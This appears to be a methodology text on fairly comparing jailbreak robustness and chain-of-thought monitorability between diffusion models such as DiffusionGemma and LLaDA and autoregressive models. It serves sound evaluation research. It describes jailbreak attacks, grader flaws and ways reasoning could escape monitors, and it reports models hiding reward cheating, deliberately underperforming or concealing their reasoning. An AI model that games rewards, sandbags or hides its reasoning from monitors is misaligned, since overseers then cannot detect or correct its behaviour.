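**Equal inference compute** suits someone with a fixed budget for running the model, such as a company that must answer within two seconds. The result depends on what the tester counts. For one block of 256 tokens, ignoring the prompt:

| | AR model | DiffusionGemma, 12 steps | DiffusionGemma, 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the network | 256 | 12 | 48 |
| Token positions processed | 256 | 3,072 | 12,288 |

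DiffusionGemma needs far fewer passes than the AR model but does much more arithmetic. If the tester matched the arithmetic by cutting steps, the diffusion model would get only one denoising step, too few for usable text. Letting the AR model do more arithmetic would be more sensible, for example by having it write 12 answers and a checker select the safest. If the tester matched passes instead, the diffusion model could use 256 steps, more than five times its recommended maximum.

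Time is usually the most practical measure, but it depends on hardware and software. Google explains that an AR model serving one user spends much of its time moving weights from memory, whereas DiffusionGemma is limited mainly by arithmetic speed. The ratio of their running times could change on a server that handles many users at once. Older masked diffusion models reprocess the whole text at every step because they cannot use the standard AR method of storing earlier results.

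A sampler's implementation can change its running time without changing its output. Zheng and colleagues found that the original diffusion sampler spent much of its time generating random numbers, and they replaced it with a mathematically equivalent sampler that was up to 20 times faster. A tester who matched models on running time using the old sampler would have given the diffusion model too few steps.

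The tester should choose the matching rule before seeing any safety results, since different rules can favour different models. The published settings should include the temperature, number of steps, random seeds, software version and numerical precision. Without the numerical precision, for example, a reader could not have known that the early diffusion results came from a faulty sampler.

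## Test prompts, attacks and graders

A comparison of two models with matched training and decoding can still be unfair if the test suits one of them better. Most published jailbreaks, and some of the graders that decide whether a jailbreak has worked, date from when nearly every large language model was autoregressive.

### Transfer and robustness

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the model under test, from transfer attacks, developed on one model and reused on another. A low success rate for a transfer attack can mean either that the target is robust or that the attack is poorly suited to it.

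Here is a made-up example with two attacks and two models:

| | Success against the AR model | Success against the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack developed on the AR model | 45% | 15% |
| Attack developed on the diffusion model | 20% | 48% |

A tester with only the AR attack (the top row) would conclude that the diffusion model is three times as safe, while a tester with only the diffusion attack would conclude that the AR model is more than twice as safe. The 15% and 20% failure rates mostly measure how well each attack transfers to the model it wasn't developed on. Each model fails nearly half the time under the attack developed on it, so neither is clearly more robust.

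Even a direct attack can be poorly suited to the model it targets. Some attack methods need the exact probability of a text, which a diffusion model can only estimate, so they may be less effective against it.

An attack that succeeds less often than the plain request may be a poor test of the model. When He and colleagues sent LLaDA the plain harmful requests from HarmBench, it gave harmful answers to 22% of them. With AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that is effective on AR models, the rate was 8%. Robustness could explain why an attack doesn't raise the rate, but it doesn't easily explain a drop of 14 percentage points. The attack probably led the model to misinterpret the request or respond to something else.

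### Equal access and equal effort

In a fair test, the attacker has the same access to both models, puts the same effort into each, and tailors the attacks to each model.

An attacker may be able to send prompts, control part of the answer, or use the weights directly. Results from attacks that only send prompts are of little use for judging an open model. Some diffusion products may offer editing features that AR products lack. A test of the product claim should include attacks through those features, because customers will have them. A test of the weights claim should use only the kinds of access that both models allow.

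Effort includes computing time, researchers' time and the number of attempts per request. Models that fail equally often on single attempts can differ widely when the attacker gets more. For example, two models might each give a harmful answer on 10% of single attempts across 100 requests. The first has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any request, while the second always fails on the same 10 requests and never on the other 90. If the attacker gets 20 attempts per request and needs only one harmful answer, the first model will fail on about 88 requests ($100(1-0.9^{20})$) and the second on 10.

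Decoder settings can cause this kind of difference. In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, temperature barely changed the average success rate of single attempts, except at the highest settings, but it greatly changed how success was spread across requests. Two paradigms could therefore have the same success rate on single attempts but very different rates when the best of 20 attempts is counted.

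A tester can develop attacks for each model on a set of practice requests, with a fixed budget, and then run all of them against both models on new requests. A request counts as a failure if any attack succeeds. Publishing the full grid of results, like the one above, lets readers see how much of a difference between the models comes from how well attacks transfer. Even with this method, a low failure rate is more provisional for a diffusion model than for an AR model, because attackers have had years to learn the weaknesses of AR models.

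### The comparison with Llama 3

To support their claim that diffusion protects against jailbreaks, He and colleagues first used GCG, an attack that requires a model's weights. It succeeded against LLaDA 1.5 on 16% of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. They contrast this with about 50% for Llama 3 8B, a figure they cite from another group's paper, *AttnGCG* (2024). The two numbers differ in much more than the paradigm:

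| | LLaDA 1.5 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 16% | About 50% |
| Source | He and colleagues' own test | *AttnGCG* |
| Pretraining | 2.3 trillion tokens | More than 15 trillion tokens |
| Later training | Supervised tuning and 350,000 preference pairs | Supervised tuning and preference or reward training, different data |
| Decoding | A diffusion model forced to write left to right | Ordinary left to right |
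| Requests | JailbreakBench | Not stated by He and colleagues |
| Attack budget | Not stated | Not stated by He and colleagues |
| Grader | JailbreakBench protocol | Not stated by He and colleagues |

The choice of grader could account for much of the gap. In *AttnGCG*, GCG succeeded against Llama 3 8B with its standard system prompt 35% of the time when a GPT model graded the answers, and 67% of the time when the grader searched for refusal phrases. The attack success rate for Llama 3 was either 19 or 51 points higher than for LLaDA 1.5, depending on the grader. He et al. do not say which setting their figure of 50% comes from.

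The choice of requests also affects how often an attack succeeds. In *The Devil Behind the Mask*, Wen, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against LLaDA 1.5, and it succeeded on 15% of JailbreakBench requests and 28% of HarmBench requests.

He and colleagues forced LLaDA 1.5 to write from left to right because GCG was designed for models that do so, and they considered this fairer. But they claim that denoising makes a model safer, and this test removed much of what is distinctive about denoising. In the notation used earlier, both models ran with something close to $d_{AR}$. If nothing else had differed, almost all of the 34-point gap would have come from the difference in weights.

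Results from separate papers can also disagree widely about the same model. Both teams ran PAIR against LLaDA 1.5 on JailbreakBench:

| LLaDA 1.5 on JailbreakBench | He and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10% | 1% |
| PAIR | 16% | 39% |
| Maximum length | 128 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Denoising steps | 32 | 32 |
| Grader | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |

The PAIR results differ by 23 points even though the model, attack and requests are the same. A 34-point gap between different models in different papers is therefore weak evidence about the paradigm. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty and needs separate treatment. Comparisons within a single study are more useful. In tests by Jeung and colleagues, the released LLaDA was less safe than LLaMA 3.1.

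### The comparison with GPT-4o

He and colleagues also ran three automated attacks on HarmBench, and all three succeeded less often against the diffusion models than against GPT-4o, an AR model from OpenAI. The attacks and benchmark were the same, but GPT-4o is a commercial product whose size, training data and safety training are undisclosed, and its interface may add filters. He and colleagues don't give its decoding settings, its answer length or the number of attempts, or say whether they ran the attacks on it themselves.

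GPT-4o is also much more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model such as LLaDA, which might fail to follow a complicated prompt, and the grader would then record a failed attack. The diffusion models had only 128 tokens for each answer and filled in four per step, which can make text worse.

The diffusion models also differed greatly from one another. PAIR succeeded against LLaDA 1.5 on 35% of HarmBench requests and against Dream on 2%. When models within one paradigm differ this much, a comparison with a single AR model can't establish the paradigm's effect.

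He et al. themselves found that attacks suited to diffusion models removed the advantage. Wen et al. found that diffusion models did roughly as well as autoregressive models on standard jailbreak tests.

### The proposed mechanism

He and colleagues suggest that denoising works like a filter. A complying word such as "Sure" may appear in an early draft, and later steps often replace it with a refusal. They define a safety distance, $D_t$, as the probability that the draft at step $t$ is unsafe, with $t$ counting down to zero at the finished answer. They then assume that it shrinks at every step:

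$$D_{t-1} \le \alpha_t D_t, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_t < 1$$

If $\alpha_t$ were 0.95 at each of 32 steps, the danger would shrink to at most 19% of its starting value ($0.95^{32}$). The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, which He and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

Their evidence for it comes from a keyword test. They sampled drafts at each denoising step and counted a draft as safe if it contained any of 28 phrases, among them "I'm sorry", "illegal", "As an" and "Hello!". For most attacks, the share of drafts without any of these phrases fell as denoising continued.

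That share could fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Early drafts consist mostly of masks or poorly matched guesses, so they rarely contain a complete phrase of any kind. As the text becomes coherent, "I can't assist" and "for example" both become more likely to appear. The curve could therefore slope downwards even if the model was bound to refuse from the start. A harmful answer would also count as safe if it mentioned that something is illegal.

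He and colleagues also estimate $\alpha_t$ as the ratio of two successive distances and multiply the estimates together for each attack. The product was well below 1 for attacks that did little harm and close to 1 for those that did a lot. But nearly everything in the product cancels:

$$\frac{D_{T-1}}{D_T}\times\frac{D_{T-2}}{D_{T-1}}\times\cdots\times\frac{D_0}{D_1}=\frac{D_0}{D_T}$$

If almost no early draft contains a refusal phrase, $D_T$ is close to 1 and the product is close to $D_0$, the share of finished answers without a refusal phrase. The result then shows that attacks that were usually refused did less harm, but not what happened between the early draft and the finished answer.

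The assumption also fails for some attacks. He and colleagues found an attack for which the distance stayed high throughout. The refusal words that Wang and colleagues tracked could appear early and then disappear, the reverse of how the proposed filter would work.

Three experiments would test the mechanism better:

- **A placebo list.** Count ordinary phrases in the same drafts. If they appear at the same pace as refusal phrases, the curve shows text forming rather than danger shrinking.
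- **More steps.** Keep the weights and answer length fixed and vary the number of denoising steps. If every step removes some danger, attack success should fall as steps are added, among answers that are equally coherent.
- **Two decoders.** Run the same weights from left to right and by diffusion, with attacks adapted to each decoder. If denoising filters out danger, diffusion should still be safer.

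### How graders disagree

Different graders can give very different attack success rates for the same answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models label the same 900 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, using the same instructions. The share each model labelled as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) likewise concludes that a reported rate can depend more on the grader than on the attack.

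A grader can agree with a reference grader on most answers and still miss nearly all the harmful ones. Llama 3.1 8B graded 900 answers from Gemma 3 12B and marked none as complying, while Bin Safi's reference grader marked 128. The two still agreed on 78% of the answers because most were clear refusals. The smaller graders usually labelled complying answers as evasive, especially when their style resembled the instructions' description of evasion.

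A grading error that affects both models equally makes the gap between them look smaller but doesn't change their ranking. An error that depends on how a model writes can mislead a comparison of paradigms. Suppose that 20% of each model's answers are harmful, and the grader recognises 90% of the harmful autoregressive answers but only 50% of the harmful diffusion answers. The measured rates will be 18% and 10%, so the diffusion model will look much safer.

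Graders tuned on AR answers could have this fault. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with human labels on 596 answers from HarmBench. HarmBench's own classifier, which was trained for the task, recognised 97% of the harmful answers. Three general chat models recognised between 6% and 65%, and adding an apology before the same harmful text often reversed their correct verdicts. HarmBench dates from 2024, before LLaDA and Dream, so this comparison doesn't measure how well any of the graders handles those models' answers.

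The classifier also flagged about 16% of the harmless answers, according to Gao's figures. Gao suggests correcting for this by multiplying the attack success rate by the grader's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. Precision was 83.5% on this set, in which 45% of the answers were harmful, but it falls when fewer answers are harmful. If only 5% of a model's answers were harmful and the classifier made errors at the same rates, it would flag 20% of them. Gao's correction would lower that only to 17%, more than three times the true rate.

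The error rates also vary between models. When Wen and colleagues used the same classifier on Dream's answers to plain HarmBench requests, it flagged none of them, presumably because clear refusals are easy to recognise. A tester therefore needs human labels for a sample of answers from each model. Wen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements of harmfulness with those of two people on 100 answers from four diffusion models, and GPT-4o agreed with each person on at least 93% of the answers. But all the answers came from the same attack and none came from an AR model, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o grades AR and diffusion models equally accurately.

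### Broken and truncated answers

A grader that checks for harmful content will mark broken text, such as the rows of zeros that Guo and Tan found, as safe. A keyword test will count the same text as a successful attack because it contains no refusal phrase. When He and colleagues ran PAIR against Dream on HarmBench, its success rate was 61% by keywords and 2% by the classifier. They don't report how many of the answers that only the keyword test counted as successes were broken, off topic or harmless.

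Counting broken answers separately can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, each model receives the same 1,000 harmful requests:

| | AR model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 200 | 150 |
| Coherent and harmless | 780 | 450 |
| Broken | 20 | 400 |
| Harmful, as a share of all answers | 20% | 15% |
| Harmful, as a share of coherent answers | 20.4% | 25% |

The diffusion model looks safer when all answers are counted, but less safe when only coherent ones are. The 15% rate is right for the model exactly as it runs today, since a broken answer gives an attacker nothing useful. But it is a poor guide to the model's safety with a better decoder. If the 400 broken answers had been coherent, the rate could have been anywhere from 15% to 55%.

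The 25% could also be misleading, because the requests that produced broken text may not be typical. The model might have refused most of them. The tester can find out by running those 400 requests again with more denoising steps. If 120 of the new answers were harmful and none were broken, the model's rate would be 27%, and the AR model would be safer. It also helps to define "broken" before the test and have people check a sample, because graders disagree about such text. For one type of prompt that often produced garbled answers, Bin Safi's eight graders each judged 100 answers, and their counts of non-refusals ranged from 49 to 100.

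Length limits cause a similar problem. A limit of 128 tokens cuts off an AR model's answer partway, perhaps before any harmful detail. A plain masked diffusion model, whose draft is as long as the limit, may write a short but complete answer, so the grader compares a fragment with a finished text. In an example from Wen and colleagues, LLaDA 1.5 refused a sensitive request when it had little space and gave a potentially harmful answer when it had more. A tester should use a limit that lets both models finish, and report how many answers reached the limit.

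### What TrustLDM measures

Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrustLDM*, built a benchmark specifically for diffusion language models. It has three parts:

- **Safety** is the share of harmful answers to 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection, and to the requests in JailbreakBench, with GPT-4o as the grader.
- **Privacy** uses 500 cases in which the model plays a database manager and a user asks for private information. A leak counts only if the answer contains the exact information.
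- **Fairness** uses 200 records of men and women. The model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the score is the largest gap in accuracy between men and women in the same income group.

Mo and colleagues tested four open models under six decoding orders, and a commercial model, Mercury Edit 2. With plain prompts, the results were as follows (lower is better, and the figures for the open models are averages over the six orders):

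| | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Private information leaked | Accuracy gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 1% | 51.5% | 12.2% |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 3% | 54.6% | 14.0% |
| LLaDA-MoE | 0% | 40.7% | 12.0% |
| Dream | 0% | 30.8% | 33.1% |
| Mercury Edit 2 | 0% | 5.4% | 16.0% |

When Mo and colleagues used an automated search for attacks adapted to each model, the open models failed on at least 97% of every part, and Mercury Edit 2 failed on 83% to 98%.

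TrustLDM is useful for finding weaknesses in diffusion models, but it can't show whether they are more or less trustworthy than AR models, because Mo and colleagues tested no AR model. Some of the attacks also use a form of input that AR models cannot accept. The plain safety requests would work for both kinds of model, but the scores are so close to zero that they would barely distinguish one good model from another.

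Broken text affects the scores too. On the privacy test, writing from right to left leaked information in 23.0% of cases, compared with 51.2% for left to right. Mo and colleagues attribute the lower figure to poor text, and they give the same explanation for the low harmful rates when models filled in tokens in random order. With plain requests, the harmful rate rose from about 1% at a length of 256 tokens to about 14% at 1,024. Under attack, it fell sharply at 1,024 tokens because the answers became repetitive or meaningless.

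A model could get a perfect fairness score without using the records. If it gave the same prediction for everyone, it would be equally accurate for men and women in each income group. Mo and colleagues also recorded accuracy, and a tester should read the two together.

A tester could use TrustLDM to compare paradigms by adding Qwen2.5 as the autoregressive counterpart to Dream. The tester would give both models the plain prompts, along with attacks adapted equally well to each, and count broken answers as a separate result.

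## Comparing how well a model's reasoning can be monitored

Attack tests count harmful answers after a model has written them. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can sometimes catch a problem that doesn't show in the answer. Engels and colleagues note that often only the reasoning reveals some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task to earn a reward or obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in the model's input. OpenAI calls preserving this monitoring a core goal of its research. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that such monitoring can work because models have to write out their reasoning on some tasks, although this text is an incomplete record of their computation.

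DiffusionGemma weakens that argument because it can compute for many denoising steps before it finishes a block of text. In June 2026, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an audit comparing DiffusionGemma's transparency with that of Gemma 4, the model it was converted from. The audit is a useful example of a paired safety comparison because one of its main results depends on a single assumption, which the researchers state and test.

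### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. The length is the number of simple operations in the chain, such as adding two numbers. Operations that run in parallel count as one step. For example, adding eight numbers in pairs takes seven additions but only three rounds, so its depth is 3.

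An AR model produces a readable token after every pass through the network. Its opaque serial depth is therefore the depth of one pass, however long the text. In DiffusionGemma, each denoising step passes on a draft of 256 tokens and also a vector (a list of numbers) for each position. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and $e_v$ is the vector that represents that token inside the network, the program passes on

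$$s_i=\sum_v p_i(v)\,e_v$$

A position that is 70% likely to be "cat" and 30% likely to be "dog" is represented by a blend of the two words' vectors, which nobody can read directly. The longest opaque chain runs through every denoising step in a block if the blend counts as unreadable, but ends after one step if it counts as readable.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) | Compared with Gemma 4 |
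|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The last two rows describe the same model. The larger figure assumes the maximum of 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16 steps, the depth would be about eight to ten times Gemma 4's.

The calculations are also approximate. The program that produced them overestimated the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28% relative to hand calculations. It also counts a sorting operation that some models use only for efficiency, which may be why this Gemma 4 model scores higher than the larger 31B version (13,750). But these errors are small compared with the difference between 1.1 and 28.6.

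### Testing whether the states are readable

Engels and colleagues tested the assumption by removing most of the information from the vectors. At each step and position, they kept only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% (at most 33 tokens), spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, and computed the vector from the altered probabilities. DiffusionGemma scored as well as before on a set of coding, mathematics and science benchmarks. It did equally well when they kept only the eight most likely tokens, so it did not need the discarded information for these tasks.

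They then checked whether the remaining tokens made sense. They ran the model on 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations and compared the tokens at each step with the finished text. A token counted as interpretable if it matched a final token within ten positions of its own, or was among the 50 tokens most similar to one of those. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens were interpretable even at the earliest steps. The top-eight rule did worse at late steps, because once the model is nearly certain of a word, the other seven tokens are mostly noise.

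This definition is broad, but the result is not trivial. At most about 1,070 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, meet it at any position, so a token drawn at random would rarely qualify. Common words and punctuation would qualify more easily.

The test does not rule out hidden information. Some early tokens fit none of the categories and might matter to a monitor. The restriction also preserves the exact probabilities of the tokens it keeps. A blend of 61% "cat" and 39% "dog" is a different vector from a blend of 60% and 40%, so the proportions could carry information that a list of words would not show. A stricter test would round the probabilities to a few levels and measure the benchmark scores again.

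Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, reject the assumption altogether. They count a state as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there and later changes have not expanded what the state can contain. DiffusionGemma has a high opaque depth because its blended vectors fail this test. LLaDA and Dream have a low opaque depth because they pass only tokens and masks between steps. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that tools for interpreting internal states can fully replace readable text, and they expect those tools to become less effective as models grow.

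Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, which is useful when choosing a design. But it ignores whether the text is in fact legible, and Sheffield and colleagues suspect that diffusion models will reason less legibly than AR models. They also discuss an alternative that requires each pass to produce only a few tokens. The choice of rule determines which diffusion models look opaque:

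| What counts as a readable state | LLaDA and Dream | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, and vectors that pass the restriction test | Low depth | Low depth |
| Only states rooted in human-understandable pretraining data | Low depth | High depth |
| Only small numbers of tokens per pass | High depth | High depth |

### The monitorability tests

Depth measures how much reasoning a model could do out of sight. Engels and colleagues used the intervention, process and outcome tests described at the start to find out what a monitor can detect, and scored the results with a measure called G-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) defines G-mean² as the monitor's true-positive rate multiplied by its true-negative rate. A monitor that catches 80% of the cases it should flag and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores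 zero because it clears none.

DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores. However, the comparison covers only six of the 12 datasets:

| Kind of test | Compared | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Three sets of exam questions with hints, one of them in code; ethical judgements after the user calls the person wrong | Competition mathematics with hints; advice that personal details might bias; two other sets of ethical judgements; deliberate failure on questions about dangerous knowledge |
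| Process | Mathematics and physics problems that require known theorems | None |
| Outcome | None | A chart-reading task with the chart removed, to see whether the model lies about completing it |

Engels and colleagues dropped the five intervention datasets because at least one model did not react enough to the change in the prompt. They dropped the outcome dataset because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it.

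Such exclusions make sense because, if a hint changes only four answers, one more detection raises the true-positive rate by 25 percentage points. Xiong and colleagues likewise exclude cases in which the intervention changes fewer than 5% of answers.

But excluding these datasets narrows the conclusion. The remaining ones are mostly exam questions, and none tests deliberate underperformance, bias from personal details or lying about a task. The evidence supports similar monitorability for hints and theorems, not for misbehaviour in general. DiffusionGemma did not lie about the missing charts, which is good, but that result can't show whether a monitor would notice if it did. A tester should report how often each model reacted or misbehaved alongside the monitorability scores, so that readers can still see differences in behaviour on the dropped datasets.

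Even on the datasets that remain, a hint may influence the two models on different questions. To avoid this problem when comparing settings of one model, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* keeps only the questions on which the intervention improved the pass rate at every setting.

Another remedy is to train the models to respond to hints. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that write out their reasoning with models that reason in vectors. Some of the vector models made no use of hints at first. One of these, CODI, solved 55.5% of a set of mathematics problems without a hint and only 30.7% when the prompt contained the correct answer. After further training on examples with hints, it solved 94.5% with the hint and almost as many as before without it. The team saved versions of each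 model throughout this training and compared them at different levels of reliance on hints.

They found that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written out. In mathematics, the written reasoning contradicted the final answer in 79% of the cases where a model had relied on the hint, and in 4% of the others. For general questions, a similar measure of mismatch was 26% and 7%, which gave a monitor weaker evidence. The same training could make some of DiffusionGemma's dropped datasets usable, although a habit created by training may be easier or harder to detect than one that arises naturally.

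### Shorter reasoning

DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every monitorability test. Engels and colleagues could not remove this difference because developers cannot set the amount of reasoning in either model. They expect it to lower DiffusionGemma's scores, since earlier work found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. If so, DiffusionGemma matched Gemma 4 despite its shorter reasoning and might score higher at equal length. But if they are wrong, the shorter reasoning could have raised its scores and hidden a real disadvantage.

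Other evidence on length is mixed. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a large AR model to reason more briefly, and its monitorability on a science test fell, as expected, from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale of 0 to 4. But in another of their experiments, the content of the reasoning mattered far more than its length. The initial model hid its cheating on coding tasks, so a monitor caught only 1.4% of cases. Training the model to make its reasoning more informative raised the detection rate to 37.4%, while rewarding it only for writing more raised the rate to 3.9%, even though the reasoning was about equally long.

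In the study of looped models, which run the same layers several times for each token, changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer responses during training could even reduce the gains in monitorability. The bias that Engels and colleagues expect is therefore plausible but not certain.

Whether to correct for length depends on the claim, since differences in training or decoding may affect monitorability partly by changing length. A tester who wants to hold length constant can compare answers of similar length. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a comparison of this kind, in which GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter output alone is unlikely to explain the drop. As with attack tests, though, the two models'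 long answers may be answers to different questions.

Another option is to repeat the tests with DiffusionGemma generating text from left to right, using the same weights. Its reasoning would probably still be shorter than Gemma 4's, but the comparison would show whether changing only the decoder affects monitorability.

### Long answers are partly autoregressive

DiffusionGemma writes long answers in blocks of 256 tokens. The program resets the vectors to zero at the start of each block, so a new block receives only the finished text of earlier ones. A monitor can read the finished blocks in order, much as it would read an AR model's reasoning.

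The monitorability tests used answers that spanned many blocks. The similar scores may therefore reflect the part of DiffusionGemma's generation that resembles Gemma 4's, and monitorability within a single block could be much lower. Engels and colleagues propose testing this with tasks that the model can reason through in fewer than 256 tokens. This will matter more if developers adopt larger blocks, because a model could then complete a complex argument within a single block.

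### Readable states and an understandable algorithm

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency, whether people can understand snapshots of a computation, from algorithmic transparency, whether they can use those snapshots to work out how the model reached its answer. The question about square numbers shows the difference. DiffusionGemma changed its answer from 9 to 8 as it filled in the reasoning. One step before it settled on 9, its predictions mixed two versions of the sentence, one with a single-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, most likely 12.

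A person can read all of those drafts, but the drafts don't prove that the reasoning caused the correction. The model might have computed the answer internally and updated both parts of the text. An experimenter could test this by rerunning the later steps while replacing the reasoning tokens with random ones. If the answer still changed to 8, the written reasoning would not have been necessary for the correction.

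Sometimes the finished text omits a step the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it. A monitor that saw only the final answer would have missed the 3. An AR model can also leave steps out of its chain of thought, but it cannot erase a token after using it.

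The drafts can also reveal things that an AR model's text does not. If the answer settles in one step and the explanation takes many more, the model probably wrote the explanation to fit the answer. But using this evidence would take a lot of compute, because the monitor would have to read the model's predictions at every step.

### Measurements for latent-reasoning models

Monitorability tests can be used on any model that writes text, regardless of its internal computation. The study of looped models ran one set of weights with four, six and eight loops, which isolates the effect of depth much as switching decoders isolates the effect of denoising. When a 1.4-billion-parameter model was prompted to hide its use of a suggested answer, its monitorability on logic problems fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. Five of the eight tasks showed no such decline. A separate comparison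 with ordinary models of similar size or depth found no consistent disadvantage for a looped model, although the models' training differed. None of the datasets in the DiffusionGemma audit include instructions to conceal reasoning, so the audit could have missed a difference that appears only with such instructions.

Developers can also compare opaque serial depth across models that are trained and decoded differently, and they can estimate it from a model's design alone. Running the whole network $k$ times per token multiplies the depth by $k$. A model that takes 1,000 reasoning steps in vectors, with no readable text between them, has 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

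The restriction test is harder to apply to other models. DiffusionGemma builds its vectors from token probabilities, so they translate naturally back into tokens, but other models' vectors may have no such link to words. Ferreira and colleagues translated the internal states of latent-reasoning models into text, which helped a monitor on mathematics but was mostly uninformative on general questions. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, usually worked better.

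Probes need their own controls. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a small looped model on a task whose input sometimes leaked the reward. Probes scored perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the model before that training and probes that saw only the input. The probes on the trained model could therefore have succeeded by detecting the leak in the prompt, without picking up anything about the model's reasoning.

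## Repeated runs, error bars and multiverse analysis

Some of the difference between two models' scores is always due to chance. A tester sees only some of the possible prompts, answers and models, and a different selection would have given somewhat different scores. An error bar estimates the size of this variation, but only for the things the tester sampled more than once.

### Levels of variation

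A safety comparison has at least four levels at which chance can enter:

| Level | What differs from one sample to the next | What repeating it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The harmful requests | A claim about requests of this kind, not only the ones in the test |
| Generations | The random choices in decoding | A claim about how the model usually answers |
| Training runs | The starting weights and the order of the data | A claim about a recipe, not only one model made with it |
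| Recipes | The data, safety training and settings | A claim about the paradigm |

Take the jailbreak comparison by He and colleagues, with attack success rates of 16% for LLaDA 1.5 and about 50% for Llama 3, and assume that each rate comes from 100 prompts. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For the difference between the two rates it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.16\times 0.84}{100}+\frac{0.50\times 0.50}{100}}=0.062$$

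or about 6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 22 to 46 points. That looks conclusive.

But this calculation treats the two models as fixed. Suppose that reasonable recipes within each paradigm give attack success rates with a standard deviation of 15 points. If a tester draws one model from each paradigm, the standard error from recipes alone is

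$$\sqrt{15^2+15^2}\approx 21 \text{ points}$$

Adding the error from prompts brings the standard error to 22 points, and the interval runs from −9 to 77 points. The same data are therefore strong evidence that one model resisted its test better than the other, but weak evidence about diffusion. Using 10,000 prompts per model would only reduce the standard error to 21 points, whereas testing five models per paradigm would cut the part due to recipes to 9.5 points.

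The 15-point figure is an assumption, but not an extreme one. In the A2D study, the standard deviation of average attack success rates was 25 points across four versions of LLaDA (the released model and one version after each of three kinds of safety training). For Dream, the standard deviation was 17 points. The training recipes were not a random sample, so they give only a rough idea of the spread.

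Using the same recipes for both paradigms removes the variation that affects both models equally, but the gap between the models can still vary widely. A2D moved the gap between LLaDA and LLaMA 3.1 from 21 points in LLaMA's favour to 7 points in LLaDA's.

In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman give the textbook standard error of a proportion as an example of a formula that understates real-life uncertainty. It leaves out misclassification and other measurement errors, so they consider it a lower bound at best, though still a useful baseline.

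### Repeating answers and grades

Many evaluations use one answer per prompt. Zhang, Cai and Chen point out in *Beyond the Singular* that this leaves the randomness of generation out of the error estimate. They propose a hierarchical model that separately estimates the variation between prompts and the variation between answers to the same prompt.

How much it helps to collect more answers depends on where the variation lies. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between prompts in their chance of drawing a harmful answer, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance between answers to the same prompt. With $n$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the standard error of a model's score is

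$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right)}$$

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 30% of the time, for a total variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and half of that variance comes from differences between prompts. With 100 prompts and one answer each, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. Collecting ten answers per prompt reduces it to 3.4 points, while using 1,000 different prompts with one answer each reduces it to 1.4 points with the same number of answers. Adding prompts is therefore better than repeating them for estimating an average score. Repeated answers are necessary when the tester wants to know which prompts are dangerous, or how well a model resists an attacker who can try many times.

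Temperature changes how many answers per prompt a tester needs. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature zero, but 90.3% at temperature 1.0. He recommends one answer per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

Graders also vary between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same answers, instructions and model version at temperature zero. The outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by about one point between runs. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other.

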